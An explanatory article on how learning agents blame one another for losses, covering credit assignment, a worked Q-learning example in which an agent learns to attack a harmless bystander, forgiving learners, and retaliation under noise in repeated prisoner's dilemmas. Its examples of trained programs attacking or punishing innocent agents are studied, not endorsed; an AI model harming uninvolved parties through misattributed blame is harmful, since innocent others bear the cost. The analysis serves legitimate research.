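# How Learning Agents Blame One Another for Bad Outcomes

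## What it means for a learning agent to blame another

In blame attribution, an agent that has suffered a loss attributes it to another agent. An agent is anything that chooses actions and bears the outcome, such as an animal, a person, a program trained by trial and error, or a language model with access to tools. The loss may be a harm or a blocked goal. For a trained program, it is a negative reward or a reward lower than the program had learned to predict. When several agents share an environment, the one closest to a loss may be a bystander, meaning an agent that was present but did not contribute to the loss. The agent that suffered the loss may then wrongly blame the bystander and attack it.

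Suppose two programs gather apples in a grid world, a simple computer environment made of squares. Program A walks to a patch where it usually finds apples, but it loses a point when it arrives. Program B is four squares away, in view. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a roughly similar game, Gathering, in which a program can also fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival.

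A can respond to its loss by changing its route to avoid the patch, visiting only when B is absent, attacking B, or treating the loss as bad luck and carrying on as before. Each response suits a different cause. If the patch itself carries a penalty, A should change its route, and B is irrelevant. If the penalty strikes at random once in fifty visits, any change is a mistake. After the first loss, A cannot tell these cases apart, because in each one it lost a point while B was present. It could tell them apart only by comparing many visits, some with B and some without.

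### Learning from reward

This kind of trial-and-error learning is called reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes its parts. A program takes an action, the environment changes, and the program may then receive a reward, which is a number. The program's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

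Many such programs work through a value estimate: a running prediction, for each situation and each available action, of how much reward will follow from there on. Distant rewards usually count for less. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount of one per cent a step shrinks a reward of 1 to 0.86 when it lies 15 steps away. After each step the program compares what came with what it had predicted, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the result:

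new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (what came − old estimate)

"What came" is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. Suppose A's estimate for stepping onto the patch with B in view is 1, the step brings a reward of −1, the estimate for what follows is 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. A's estimate then falls to 0.8, and A learns nothing else from the event. The estimate is for making a particular move when A sees a particular scene, and B affects it only as part of that scene.

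Credit assignment means deciding which earlier action, event or agent is responsible for an outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues stress that feedback tends to come late and carry little information about causes, which makes it hard to separate luck from the effect of a good decision. In one of their small examples, only the first move affects whether a reward arrives, even though later moves are closer to it in time. Their survey covers only one agent's decisions and leaves out the problem of finding which of several agents produced a reward. Blame attribution is that multi-agent problem applied to losses.

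The simplest way to train several programs together is to let each learn from its own reward and treat the others as part of the environment, like walls or weather. A program trained this way is called an independent learner. Leibo and colleagues used this design and described it as a kind of bounded rationality, since the programs do not reason about one another's learning. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an independent learner still depends on the other agents, because their actions help determine its rewards and observations. When one program changes its behavior, the environment changes for the others. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) attributes biased estimates to this instability, since a program cannot easily tell whether its rewards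 shifted because of its own actions or because the other programs' policies changed.

### Association, judgement and punishment

"A blames B" can mean at least three things. A may have lowered its value estimates for situations that contain B. A may have judged or said that B caused the loss. Or A may have punished B for it. In people these often occur together, which is why we use one word for all three, but a program can easily do one without the others.

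After several bad visits, A may turn back whenever B is near the patch. A cannot put anything into words and never fires its beam, so it has formed an association without judging or punishing B. A language model that reads a log of the game and writes "agent B caused this" has made a judgement. If its parameters stay fixed and it cannot act on B, it forms no association and delivers no punishment. Similarly, *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) mentions laboratory participants who rate how much blame a fictitious character deserves without feeling any anger.

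A program that always fires at the nearest agent after a loss would perform the act alone, hitting B without learning or judging anything. Chance can produce the same appearance. During training, the programs of Leibo and colleagues chose actions at random on at least one step in ten. One of their eight actions was firing the beam, so on average they fired it at least once every eighty steps, regardless of what they had learned. If one of those random shots struck B just after A's loss, it would look exactly like revenge.

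The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) draws a related distinction between causal blame, as when a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour, and interpersonal blame, which a person gives up when they forgive someone. Forgiving someone does not change the judgement that they caused the harm. Philosophers disagree about what interpersonal blame is. Some identify it with a judgement, others with an emotion such as resentment, and others with a change of intentions or a form of protest. Two cases in the entry count against the judgement view. A criminal may recognise that a partner's deed was wrong but admire its skill, which suggests that judgement is not enough for blame. People also sometimes go on blaming someone they know to be blameless, which suggests that judgement is not necessary either. Whichever theory is right, a drop in a learning agent's value estimate does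 not justify saying that the agent feels resentment, so the causal sense of blame is the safer starting point.

### Why one agent attacks another

If A fires at B, the attack may have nothing to do with blame. Instrumental aggression benefits the attacker by removing a competitor, whatever the competitor did before. In Gathering, firing the beam earns no points, so an agent gains only from the extra apples it can then collect. Retaliation is an attack on the agent that the attacker believes caused its loss. Displaced aggression targets someone other than the source of the provocation. *The Effect of Bystander Features on Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations* describes the typical human case, in which a person is reluctant to confront a powerful provocateur and attacks an innocent target instead. It is less clear why the aggressor picks one innocent target over another, a question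 that Fan and Gong (2025) call underexplored in *Blame the Player, Not the Game?*.

No single attack reveals its kind. An experimenter has to change the circumstances and see whether the attack changes with them.

| Kind of attack on B | If no loss came first | If the attack can bring no gain | If A sees clearly that a third agent, C, caused the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental aggression | Continues | Stops | Stays on whichever rival is worth removing |
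| Retaliation | Stops | Continues, at least for a time | Moves to C |
| Displaced aggression | Stops | Continues, at least for a time | Stays on B |

The last column matters most because it separates mistaken retaliation from displaced aggression. If A fires at B because it wrongly believes that B took its apple, B is innocent, as in displaced aggression, but the attack is still retaliation. Clear evidence that C took the apple would redirect A's attack to C, but it would not change displaced aggression, which doesn't depend on A believing that B is guilty.

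Removing the gain is a less reliable test when the attacker is a trained program. Such a program probably learned to retaliate because retaliating once increased its reward, for instance by driving B away from the patch. If training continues after the gain is removed, the program will gradually stop retaliating, and what began as retaliation will look instrumental. The test is more reliable if the experimenter stops training before removing the gain.

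The usual laboratory tasks for studying aggression in people provoke the participant and then measure the response, which suits retaliation. Schleicher, Käss and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring proactive-instrumental aggression in adolescents and young adults*, tried to remove the provocation. They told 54 people aged 12 to 19 that they would compete in a quiz, for an extra €10 voucher, against an opponent who did not in fact exist. Each participant divided 20 sealed envelopes, keeping ten and giving ten to the opponent. The envelopes were numbered by difficulty, from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very difficult). An even split gave the opponent a total of 55, and the harshest split gave 80.

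A high total cannot reflect revenge, since the opponent had done nothing, but it is less clear what else it measures. The totals correlated with caregivers' reports of rule-breaking, but not with the participants' own reports of proactive (instrumental) aggression. A teenager who simply wants the voucher is not obviously aggressive. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* also notes that researchers dispute any strict division between reactive and proactive aggression, because one person can show both. Even a single shot can be both retaliatory and instrumental, if A hits back at B and then collects B's apples.

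### A working test for scapegoating

*A dual-motive model of scapegoating* defines scapegoating as blaming a person or group excessively for a negative outcome. It proposes that people do this to reduce guilt over their own responsibility, or to keep a sense of control by finding a clear explanation for an outcome that otherwise has none. Both motives are plausible in people, but it is hard even to look for them in a program. A test that fits every kind of agent therefore leaves motive out and counts as scapegoating any case where an agent blames or punishes a target for a loss to which the target contributed nothing, or far less than the penalty would imply.

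To apply the test, an investigator needs to know what the target, B, contributed, which means working out what would have happened if B had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same. If A would have lost the point wherever B stood, B contributed nothing. This is harder to work out when several agents each add to the damage. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares formal scores for dividing the blame among them.

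The investigator also needs evidence that the penalty was a response to the loss. If A fires at B whether or not there has been a loss, B is a victim but not a scapegoat. *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities* (Bauer, Cahlikova and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in Slovakia that measured how people punished an unrelated bystander after someone had harmed a member of their own group, and how they punished when nobody had done any harm. When there was no harm, the experiment found no evidence of discrimination against the Roma minority. Without that baseline, harsh treatment of Roma bystanders after a harm could just as well have reflected a prejudice that participants would have acted on anyway.

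Displaced aggression against a bystander meets the test, and so does retaliation against an agent wrongly believed to have caused the loss. Instrumental aggression does not, even when the victim is innocent, because the attacker is not responding to a loss.

### Errors about cause and errors about intent

A can be wrong about what B did or what B intended. A is wrong about the cause if it attributes a bare patch to B when the patch was bare because apples regrow at random. A is wrong about intent if B took the apples without knowing that A was on its way to them, and A treats this as hostile. Psychologists use the term "hostile attribution" for interpreting harm of unclear origin as intended.

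In Malle and colleagues' account of human blame, a person first notices that an event has violated a norm, then determines whether some agent caused it, and only then judges whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, the person weighs the agent's reasons. If not, the person considers whether the agent should and could have prevented the event. A may therefore fairly blame B for carelessly causing an accident, without imagining any malice. And if A is wrong about the cause, it can reason carefully about the motives of an agent that had no part in the event.

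Mistakes about cause and mistakes about intent need different remedies. A log of who took which apple is enough to establish cause, but to establish intent, A would have to find out what B could see at the time and what B was trying to do. A mistake about intent is hard even to define for an independent learner, because its training gives it no separate representation of another agent's aims. If it learns to avoid a harmless B, it has at most made a mistake about cause. Calling this hostile attribution would imply that the program has an opinion about B's purposes.

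### Where the evidence comes from

Several research fields study aspects of how learning agents blame one another. Reinforcement learning researchers study credit assignment, mostly to improve performance. Game theorists ask when retaliation is worthwhile and what happens after an accident triggers it. Biologists and psychologists have run experiments on frustrated animals and people. Computer scientists have trained simulated agents to compete and to punish, and have asked language models who is at fault in a described event. Engineers who build teams of AI agents record failed tasks and try to find the agent and the step where things went wrong. These groups can observe quite different things. For example, a psychologist can ask participants for their reasons but can't rerun an episode with one agent removed, as the designer of a simulation can.

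Even when people and programs behave alike, a result about people carries over to programs only if the same mechanism produces the behaviour in both. There is some basis for comparing their learned associations. Leibo and colleagues note that researchers have observed temporal-difference predictions, the kind that the update rule above adjusts, in the brain, and that this class of algorithm is a candidate theory of habit learning in animals. There is less basis for comparing explicit judgements. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that communities set standards of evidence for blame and expect people to justify the blame they express, because blaming has downsides for everyone involved. A program that learns only from apples answers to no such community, so there is no reason to expect it to show the caution that social pressure produces in people, or the guilt that may lie behind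 some human scapegoating.

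## How learning from reward can link a loss to a bystander

A program can learn to attack a bystander without representing other agents at all. Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods of learning from reward, is enough. It is a version of the update rule described earlier, and it assumes that the program will take the best action it knows from the next scene onwards. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, write the rule for an independent learner like this:

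new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, u)]

Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in scene s.

| Term | Meaning for program A | How another agent, B, can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| s | The scene A observes before it acts | Only by being visible in it |
| a | A's own action | Not at all |
| r | The reward A receives | B's actions can change the number, which carries no trace of who changed it |
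| s′ | The scene A observes afterwards | B can appear in it, vanish from it or alter it |
| max Q(s′, u) | A's stored estimate for the best action u in that next scene | Through A's past experience of scenes that look the same |
| α and γ | The learning rate and the discount on later rewards | Not at all |

No term refers to B. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) contrasted this design, independent learning, with joint-action learning, in which an agent sees what the others did and keeps a separate estimate for every combination of actions. With seven agents and six actions each, the independent learners store 42 estimates per scene between them, while a single joint-action learner needs 279,936.

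The drawback of independent learning is that, as described earlier, an agent cannot tell a change in a teammate's behaviour from chance. The problem is worse when agents explore by trying random actions. If ten agents each explore on one step in ten, at least one is exploring on 65 per cent of steps, according to a formula from Matignon and colleagues.

A can link a loss to B only through its estimates of scenes. If losses tend to follow scenes that contain B, those scenes get low estimates. If A also has an action that makes B disappear, that action leads to a scene with a higher estimate, so A will learn to favour it.

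### A harmless neighbour in a toxic area

An invented example shows how an agent can link a loss to a bystander. Agent A spends half its time in each of two areas that look identical to it. In the toxic area it suffers a loss of 1 with probability 0.5, and in the safe area it never suffers a loss. Agent B is harmless but prefers the toxic area, so B is beside A for 80 per cent of the time A spends there and 20 per cent of the time A spends in the safe area.

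Each round has two moments. At the first, A sees whether B is beside it and may attack, which lowers A's reward by 0.1 and removes B for the rest of the round. At the second, A looks again, and the loss either occurs or does not. A stays in the same area for the whole round, and later losses count as much as immediate ones.

When B is in view, A is in the toxic area four times out of five, so its average loss is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. When B is out of view, the average is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. As long as attacks are rare, Q-learning estimates both averages correctly. A then uses them to decide what to do when B is in view.

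| | Leave B alone | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss A expects, using its stored estimate for the next scene | 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Loss A will really suffer on average | 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |

A attacks B, and each attack leaves A 0.1 worse off. The stored figure of 0.1 is accurate for rounds in which B was absent from the start, most of which took place in the safe area. But A applies it to rounds in which it has driven B away. Most of those take place in the toxic area, and removing B has no effect on the toxin.

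Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan analysed this flaw in general in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. In one of their examples, two different starting signals lead to middle scenes that look the same. A payoff of 2 reliably follows one signal and not the other. A learner that updates one step at a time gives both signals the same value, because it relies only on the stored value of the middle scene. They also proved that failing to distinguish just two situations can make the total loss arbitrarily large.

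Over the whole of training, B is a scapegoat. A attacks B only because of losses in earlier rounds, and B caused none of them. If a designer removed the toxin before training, A would have no reason to give up 0.1 to drive B away. An observer who saw only one round would call the attack instrumental aggression, because no loss comes before it in that round.

### What corrects the error

A could wait until the round ends and update its estimate for attacking with all the losses that followed. Because A is still in the same area after the attack, that total averages 0.5, against 0.4 for leaving B alone, and A stops attacking. These totals, called full returns, vary more and take longer to average out because each one includes the effects of every later chance event. Many programs therefore blend the two methods, using a setting called λ that runs from 0 (one step, then the stored estimate)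 to 1 (the full return). In the toxic-area example, while attacks are rare, the estimated loss from attacking is 0.2 + 0.3λ, so A leaves B alone only if λ is above two thirds.

The disagreement between the two methods can help reveal missing information. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gap between them is zero when the current observation contains everything needed to predict what comes next, and almost always above zero in a broad class of environments that hide something. For A's attack, the gap is 0.3, the difference between 0.2 and 0.5. This would show A that the scenes leave out something important, but not that the missing factor is the toxin.

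Better observation removes the error. If A could smell the toxin, it would keep separate estimates for the two areas. In the toxic area it would expect to lose 0.5 by leaving B alone and 0.6 by attacking, and in the safe area 0 and 0.1. Even without detecting the toxin, A could avoid the error by remembering that it had just attacked. It would then treat "B absent after my attack" as a separate scene, with an average loss of 0.4. Allen and colleagues trained agents to develop a memory that shrinks the gap between the two kinds of estimate. In difficult environments with hidden information, these agents often did significantly better than agents with an ordinary memory, and never worse.

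More frequent attacks also move the estimate in the right direction, but less reliably. Each attack adds a moment without B with an average loss of 0.4, which raises the stored figure above 0.1. Attacking starts to look worse than restraint once more than two thirds of all moments without B follow an attack. In the example, half of the rounds begin without B, so even if A always attacks, only half of these moments follow an attack. The stored figure is then 0.25 and the estimated loss from attacking is 0.35, which is still lower than the estimated loss from restraint, so A keeps attacking.

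If B were present at the start of three rounds in four, with the same loss rates, constant attacks would raise the apparent loss to 0.425 and A would stop attacking. Moments without B would then again come mostly from the safe area, the stored figure would fall, and A would start attacking again. More generally, Singh and colleagues note that when part of the situation is hidden, the estimates Q-learning reaches depend on the policy it follows while learning.

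### Losses that would have fallen anyway

An attack can also seem to work because of when it happens. Suppose A has a one-in-four chance of a loss in each round, whatever A and B do. A will average 2.5 losses in ten rounds, but about one in thirteen sets of ten rounds will have five or more. If A attacks B only after such a bad set, A's losses will appear to fall by at least half on average, because the next ten rounds still average 2.5. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Unusually bad spells tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so almost any reaction to a bad spell will look effective.

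To remove the illusion, A has to attack after some bad spells, hold back after others, and compare the results. Either choice will be followed by 2.5 losses on average, and attacking will carry an extra penalty.

Ordinary Q-learning largely avoids this mistake because it compares estimates for different actions in the same scene, rather than losses before and after an action. This protection fails if A attacks after every bad spell, because A then never learns what happens when it holds back. A person or language model reading a log of events has no such built-in protection, and can easily conclude that B caused the losses because they fell after B was removed.

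### Blaming one's own action for a partner's mistake

An independent learner can also make the opposite error and blame its own action for what a partner did. The standard demonstration is Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, in which two agents choose actions at the same time and receive the same payoff.

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
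| Agent plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is for both to play a, but early in training the partner still chooses more or less at random. If the partner picks each action equally often, the agent's average reward is −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c, according to Matignon and colleagues. Whenever the partner plays b against the agent's a, the −30 lowers the agent's estimate for a. The agent then moves towards c, which has the highest average reward against a random partner.

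The error is hard to escape because the partner has the same problem, so each agent needs the other to commit to a first. Action a becomes the agent's best choice only once the partner plays it more than 61 per cent of the time, if the partner divides its other choices evenly between b and c.

Claus and Boutilier found that their learners almost always settled on c first. One of them then learned that b against c gives a reward of 6 instead of 5. The other learned that b against b gives 7, and they both stayed with b. Joint-action learners could see each other's choices but did not do much better. They had learned that a with a gives 11, but they chose actions by averaging over their partner's past choices, which produced much the same ranking as for learners that couldn't see those choices.

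Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this failure relative overgeneralization. Agents prefer a worse joint outcome because each agent's action in it is a better choice when its partners act arbitrarily. They ran ordinary Q-learning on the climbing game 10,000 times, and it found the best pair of actions in 17 per cent of runs.

### Learners that forgive, and what it costs

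One remedy is to discount bad results, on the assumption that a partner's exploration probably caused them. The extreme version, distributed Q-learning, raises an estimate after a better result and never lowers it. Matignon and colleagues describe a milder version, hysteretic Q-learning, which uses a larger learning rate when a result is better than the current estimate and a smaller one when it is worse. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that setting the two rates equal gives ordinary Q-learning.

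Suppose the rates are 0.1 for better results and 0.01 for worse ones, the defaults in Wei and Luke's experiments. A payoff of −30 then lowers an estimate of 0 by 0.3 instead of 3. Against a partner that chooses at random, the estimates for a, b and c settle near 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, so the agent now ranks a first and keeps trying it.

In lenient learning, an agent ignores most bad results at first and learns from more of them as it gains experience. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a "temperature" that falls every time the agent uses it. While the temperature is high, the agent usually ignores results below its current estimate. At the default settings, it learns from about 2 per cent of these results at first and about 39 per cent after some 640 uses of the action. The reasoning is that early failures probably come from partners who are still learning, whereas later ones are more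 likely to reflect the action itself.

Both methods work less well when bad results come from chance rather than from a partner. Wei and Luke also tested versions of the climbing game with random payoffs. In one version, when both agents choose b, they receive either 14 or 0, which still averages 7. A learner that remembers only good results will value b at 14 and prefer it to a, which could give it 11. The table shows the share of their 10,000 runs in which each type of learner found the best pair of actions.

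| Learner | Fixed payoffs | Random payoff for b with b only | Random payoffs for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Distributed (never lowers an estimate) | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic (lowers estimates slowly) | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient (forgiving at first) | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The exact figures depend on tuning. Using 500 trials and their own settings, Matignon and colleagues found that hysteretic learners succeeded in 82 per cent of trials when one payoff was random and in none when all payoffs were. In both sets of experiments, learning slowly from bad results solved the game with fixed payoffs but became unreliable as more of the payoffs became random.

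The toxic-area example shows the same drawback. With learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, a hysteretic learner in the original example would leave B alone, because attacking carries a penalty of 0.1 and the learner expects a loss of only about 0.06 when B is in view. But if it could recognise the toxic area, it would estimate the area's average loss of 0.5 as about 0.09, so it would have little reason to avoid a real hazard.

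Lenient learning has other drawbacks. It is slower than greedier methods, and it can fail if its starting estimates are too high, because it then ignores the ordinary results that would correct them. Its success also depends heavily on how the partner learns. Two lenient learners solved the fixed climbing game in 9,999 of 10,000 runs, but when Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with an ordinary Q-learner, the pair solved it in only 27. The ordinary learner still lowered its estimates of its own actions when its partner's exploration caused bad results, and the lenient learner could not make up for that.

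These results come from games in which all agents share one reward, so a partner never gains from the agent's loss. When agents compete for apples, one that treats its losses as a rival's honest mistakes could let that rival take food indefinitely. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have since built optimism into policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. It adds that researchers have usually introduced optimism through ad hoc devices such as unequal learning rates, and it proposes interpreting optimism as risk-seeking. On that view, a forgiving learner takes a risk by assuming that its bad results came from another agent's accidental mistakes.

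### Help that nobody sees

A learner can also misjudge its partners because it never sees them help. Malenfant and Richards studied this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a small grid world where two agents each have a locked door and share one key. An agent that opens its own door earns 0.5. If both agents open their doors, each earns a further 1, so the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around its position, so an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it yet.

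Agents trained with each of the nine learning methods tested opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Several of the methods were designed to assign credit within a team, including one that uses counterfactual comparisons. Some agents almost entirely stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

Telling each agent its own last action did help. With that information and a memory to retain it, agents trained by a plain policy-gradient method opened both doors far more often than chance, although their success varied widely between runs. The three team-based methods still failed when given the same information. Some of the evidence the agents had lacked was therefore about their own actions. An agent that has no record of dropping the key cannot connect the drop with the later reward, just as A in the toxic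 area cannot connect its losses with its removal of B.

Malenfant and Richards also added a correction term to the learning rule to account for how the shared reward changes as the partner learns. A version that used only the agent's own policy gave the steadiest results, but it requires the designer to know in advance which part of the reward is shared. The term's derivation also assumes episodes that have already succeeded, so the experimental improvement is better evidence for the term than the derivation is. The task is small, and the failure of some methods remains unexplained.

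The experiment shows that learners can completely miss a partner's contribution even when they share the partner's goals. This is only part of what blame would require, because the experiment includes no attacks or accusations. If such a learner could also punish, it would have no record of past help to weigh against a bad outcome.

### Frustration written in by hand

None of the learners described so far has anything that corresponds to anger or frustration, but some researchers have deliberately added such states. In *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) surveyed 52 papers that combine emotion with reinforcement learning. They stress that the agents do not learn their emotions. A designer attaches the emotion to a quantity the program already calculates, such as a value estimate, and the emotion may then speed up learning or signal the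 program's state to a human user. Several of the models draw on appraisal theory, in which anger arises when someone judges an event harmful to their goals, holds another actor responsible and feels some power to respond. The designer of a program built on that definition must supply a rule for deciding who is responsible.

*I Feel I Feel You* (Melhart, Yannakakis and Liapis, 2020) gives an example from a game in which a person shoots at a computer-controlled opponent that is trying to catch them. The opponent has a frustration score between 0 and 100, which rises when a shot hits the opponent, when the player gets further away and when the opponent loses sight of the player. The score slowly falls while the opponent searches the maze. As the score rises, the opponent moves faster, its field of view narrows and it takes more dangerous routes through fire. At the highest levels it moves jerkily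 and barely senses its surroundings.

Melhart and colleagues chose which events raise the score and what a high score does, drawing on psychological theories of frustration and observations of frustrated human players. An observer could easily think the resulting program gets angry when someone thwarts it. This scripted behavior works well for studying how people perceive a frustrated opponent, which was the researchers' purpose, but it cannot show that blocked goals lead to aggression, because they built in that link.

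The opponent also could not have blamed the wrong agent, because the player is the only other agent in the maze and the frustration score affects how the opponent chases, not whom. To find out whether frustration can be learned, a researcher would have to train a program without a frustration score, block its goal after training, and look for an internal change that makes it more likely to attack even when attacking brings no reward. Adding a third agent could also test whether the program attacks the agent that blocked it.

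## Retaliation in repeated games when accidents happen

An independent learner has no explicit rule for answering another agent's moves. Game theorists usually start from such a rule and ask what happens when two agents follow it. Their standard setting is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice until both have moved. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, use these points for each round:

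| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

In any single round, A earns more by defecting, whatever B does. But two defectors earn 1 each, while two cooperators earn 3 each. In the noisy version of the game, each intended move has a small chance of being switched to its opposite, so an agent that means to cooperate sometimes defects, and one that means to punish sometimes cooperates. Neither agent can tell whether the other meant its move.

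When B defects, B causes A's loss, so A can be wrong only about B's intent. The simplest retaliating strategies can't make that mistake because they respond only to B's move.

### How one accident becomes a feud

An agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Suppose two such agents, A and B, are cooperating until A accidentally defects in round 2. In round 3, B copies that defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 4, A copies B's defection, while B cooperates again. They continue to take turns defecting, each retaliating for the other's last defection. Only another accident can break the pattern, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation.

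In the long run the pair cooperates only half the time. Let x be the share of rounds in which each agent cooperates, and e the chance of an accident. An agent cooperates either because its partner cooperated in the last round and no accident happened, or because its partner defected and an accident reversed the copy:

x = (1 − e)x + e(1 − x)

This simplifies to ex = e(1 − x), so x is one half whatever the value of e. Making accidents rarer only slows the decline in cooperation. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, cooperation falls to about 57 per cent after 100 rounds. If one in a thousand goes wrong, the same fall takes about 1,000 rounds. Eventually all four combinations of moves become equally common, and each agent averages 2.25 points instead of 3. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two agents choosing their moves by coin toss would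 do just as well.

Cooperation stays at one half only because accidents happen in both directions, so players sometimes cooperate when they meant to defect. If only cooperation could go wrong, the equation would be x = (1 − e)x, and the pair would end up defecting permanently.

### What the forgiving strategies forgive

*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that some unconditional generosity can repair tit-for-tat without exposing the agent to exploitation. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after a defection with a fixed probability g. If one move in a hundred goes wrong and g is 0.3, two generous agents cooperate in about 97 per cent of rounds.

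Generosity has to be limited because a generous agent also forgives deliberate defections. An exploiter could defect every other round, earning 5 points when it defects and, in the next round, 3 if its partner forgives it and 0 if not. If the partner forgives with probability g, the exploiter averages (5 + 3g)/2, which exceeds the 3 points for steady cooperation when g is above one third. Below that level, the exploiter would do better by cooperating, but a forgiving agent can still score worse against defectors than plain tit-for-tat does. With g at 0.3, it averages 0.7 points against a partner that always defects, whereas tit-for-tat averages almost 1.

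Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it always forgives an isolated accident. According to *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016), the strategy is exploitable because it is predictable. An agent that defects every other round is never punished and averages 4 points a round, while its partner averages 1.5.

An agent using contrite tit-for-tat tracks which agent is in the wrong. If it defects without provocation, it loses its good standing, and it regains it by cooperating. Its partner may punish it once, and it does not retaliate. An agent using win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, does not track standing. It repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. The table shows how three pairs of agents play after A's accident in round 2.

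| Round | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A defects | A defects | A defects |
| 3 | B defects | B defects | Both defect |
| 4 | A defects | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| 5 | B defects | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

A contrite agent forgives a punishment that it has earned. An exploiter gains little from this as long as both agents see the same moves, because the contrite agent answers an unprovoked defection by defecting until the exploiter cooperates again. But if B mistakenly sees A defect, each considers itself the injured party, and the feud returns. An exploiter could also pretend to have seen a defection and present its own as punishment. Au and Nau add that contrition is less useful when an agent doesn't know whether an accident changed its own move. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that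 generous tit-for-tat is highly effective among agents that have not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat is even more effective among agents that have.

Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation without working out who was at fault. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that it did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations. However, it keeps switching back to cooperation against a partner that always defects. That partner earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, while the win-stay, lose-shift agent averages 0.5. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, found that both types of learning agent they tested learned to exploit this cycle at every noise level above zero. The strategy can also treat a harmless partner badly, because if it accidentally defects against an agent that always cooperates, it earns 5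 and goes on defecting. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that the strategy is evolutionarily stable only when cooperation brings large benefits, errors are rare and both agents move at the same time.

### Inferring defection from a low reward

Win-stay, lose-shift needs only the agent's own payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, extended this idea to larger games in which an agent cannot see what its partner does. They first train two policies. One maximises the agent's own reward, and the other maximises the sum of both agents' rewards. During the game, the agent compares its average reward so far with a threshold:

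threshold = (1 − α) × average reward if both cooperate + α × average reward if only the agent cooperates

The agent follows the cooperative policy above the threshold and the selfish policy otherwise. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how lenient the agent is.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two guarantees for very long games in which average rewards settle at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting position. If the partner always cooperates, both agents end up with the cooperative reward. If the partner keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner can earn no more than it would from mutual defection. A partner can also speed up reconciliation by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

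Luck matters more in shorter games, so they set the threshold by simulation. They simulate one batch of games between two cooperators and another between a cooperator and a defector. They replace the cooperative average with a low percentile of the rewards from the games between cooperators. In one example, they use the tenth percentile and set α to 0.05.

The method was tested in Fishery, a game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Fish appear at random on either side and mature as they swim across. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature fish 3, so a cooperative agent leaves the young ones for its partner to catch once they mature. The reward-based agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

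Bad luck can still make such an agent punish an innocent partner. If few fish happen to appear across the lake, the agent's total may drop below the threshold. It then starts catching young fish, which leaves fewer mature ones for its partner. The partner did nothing to cause the loss, so this counts as scapegoating under a definition that ignores motive. With the threshold set at the tenth percentile, slightly fewer than one in ten games between cooperators would be below it at any given moment.

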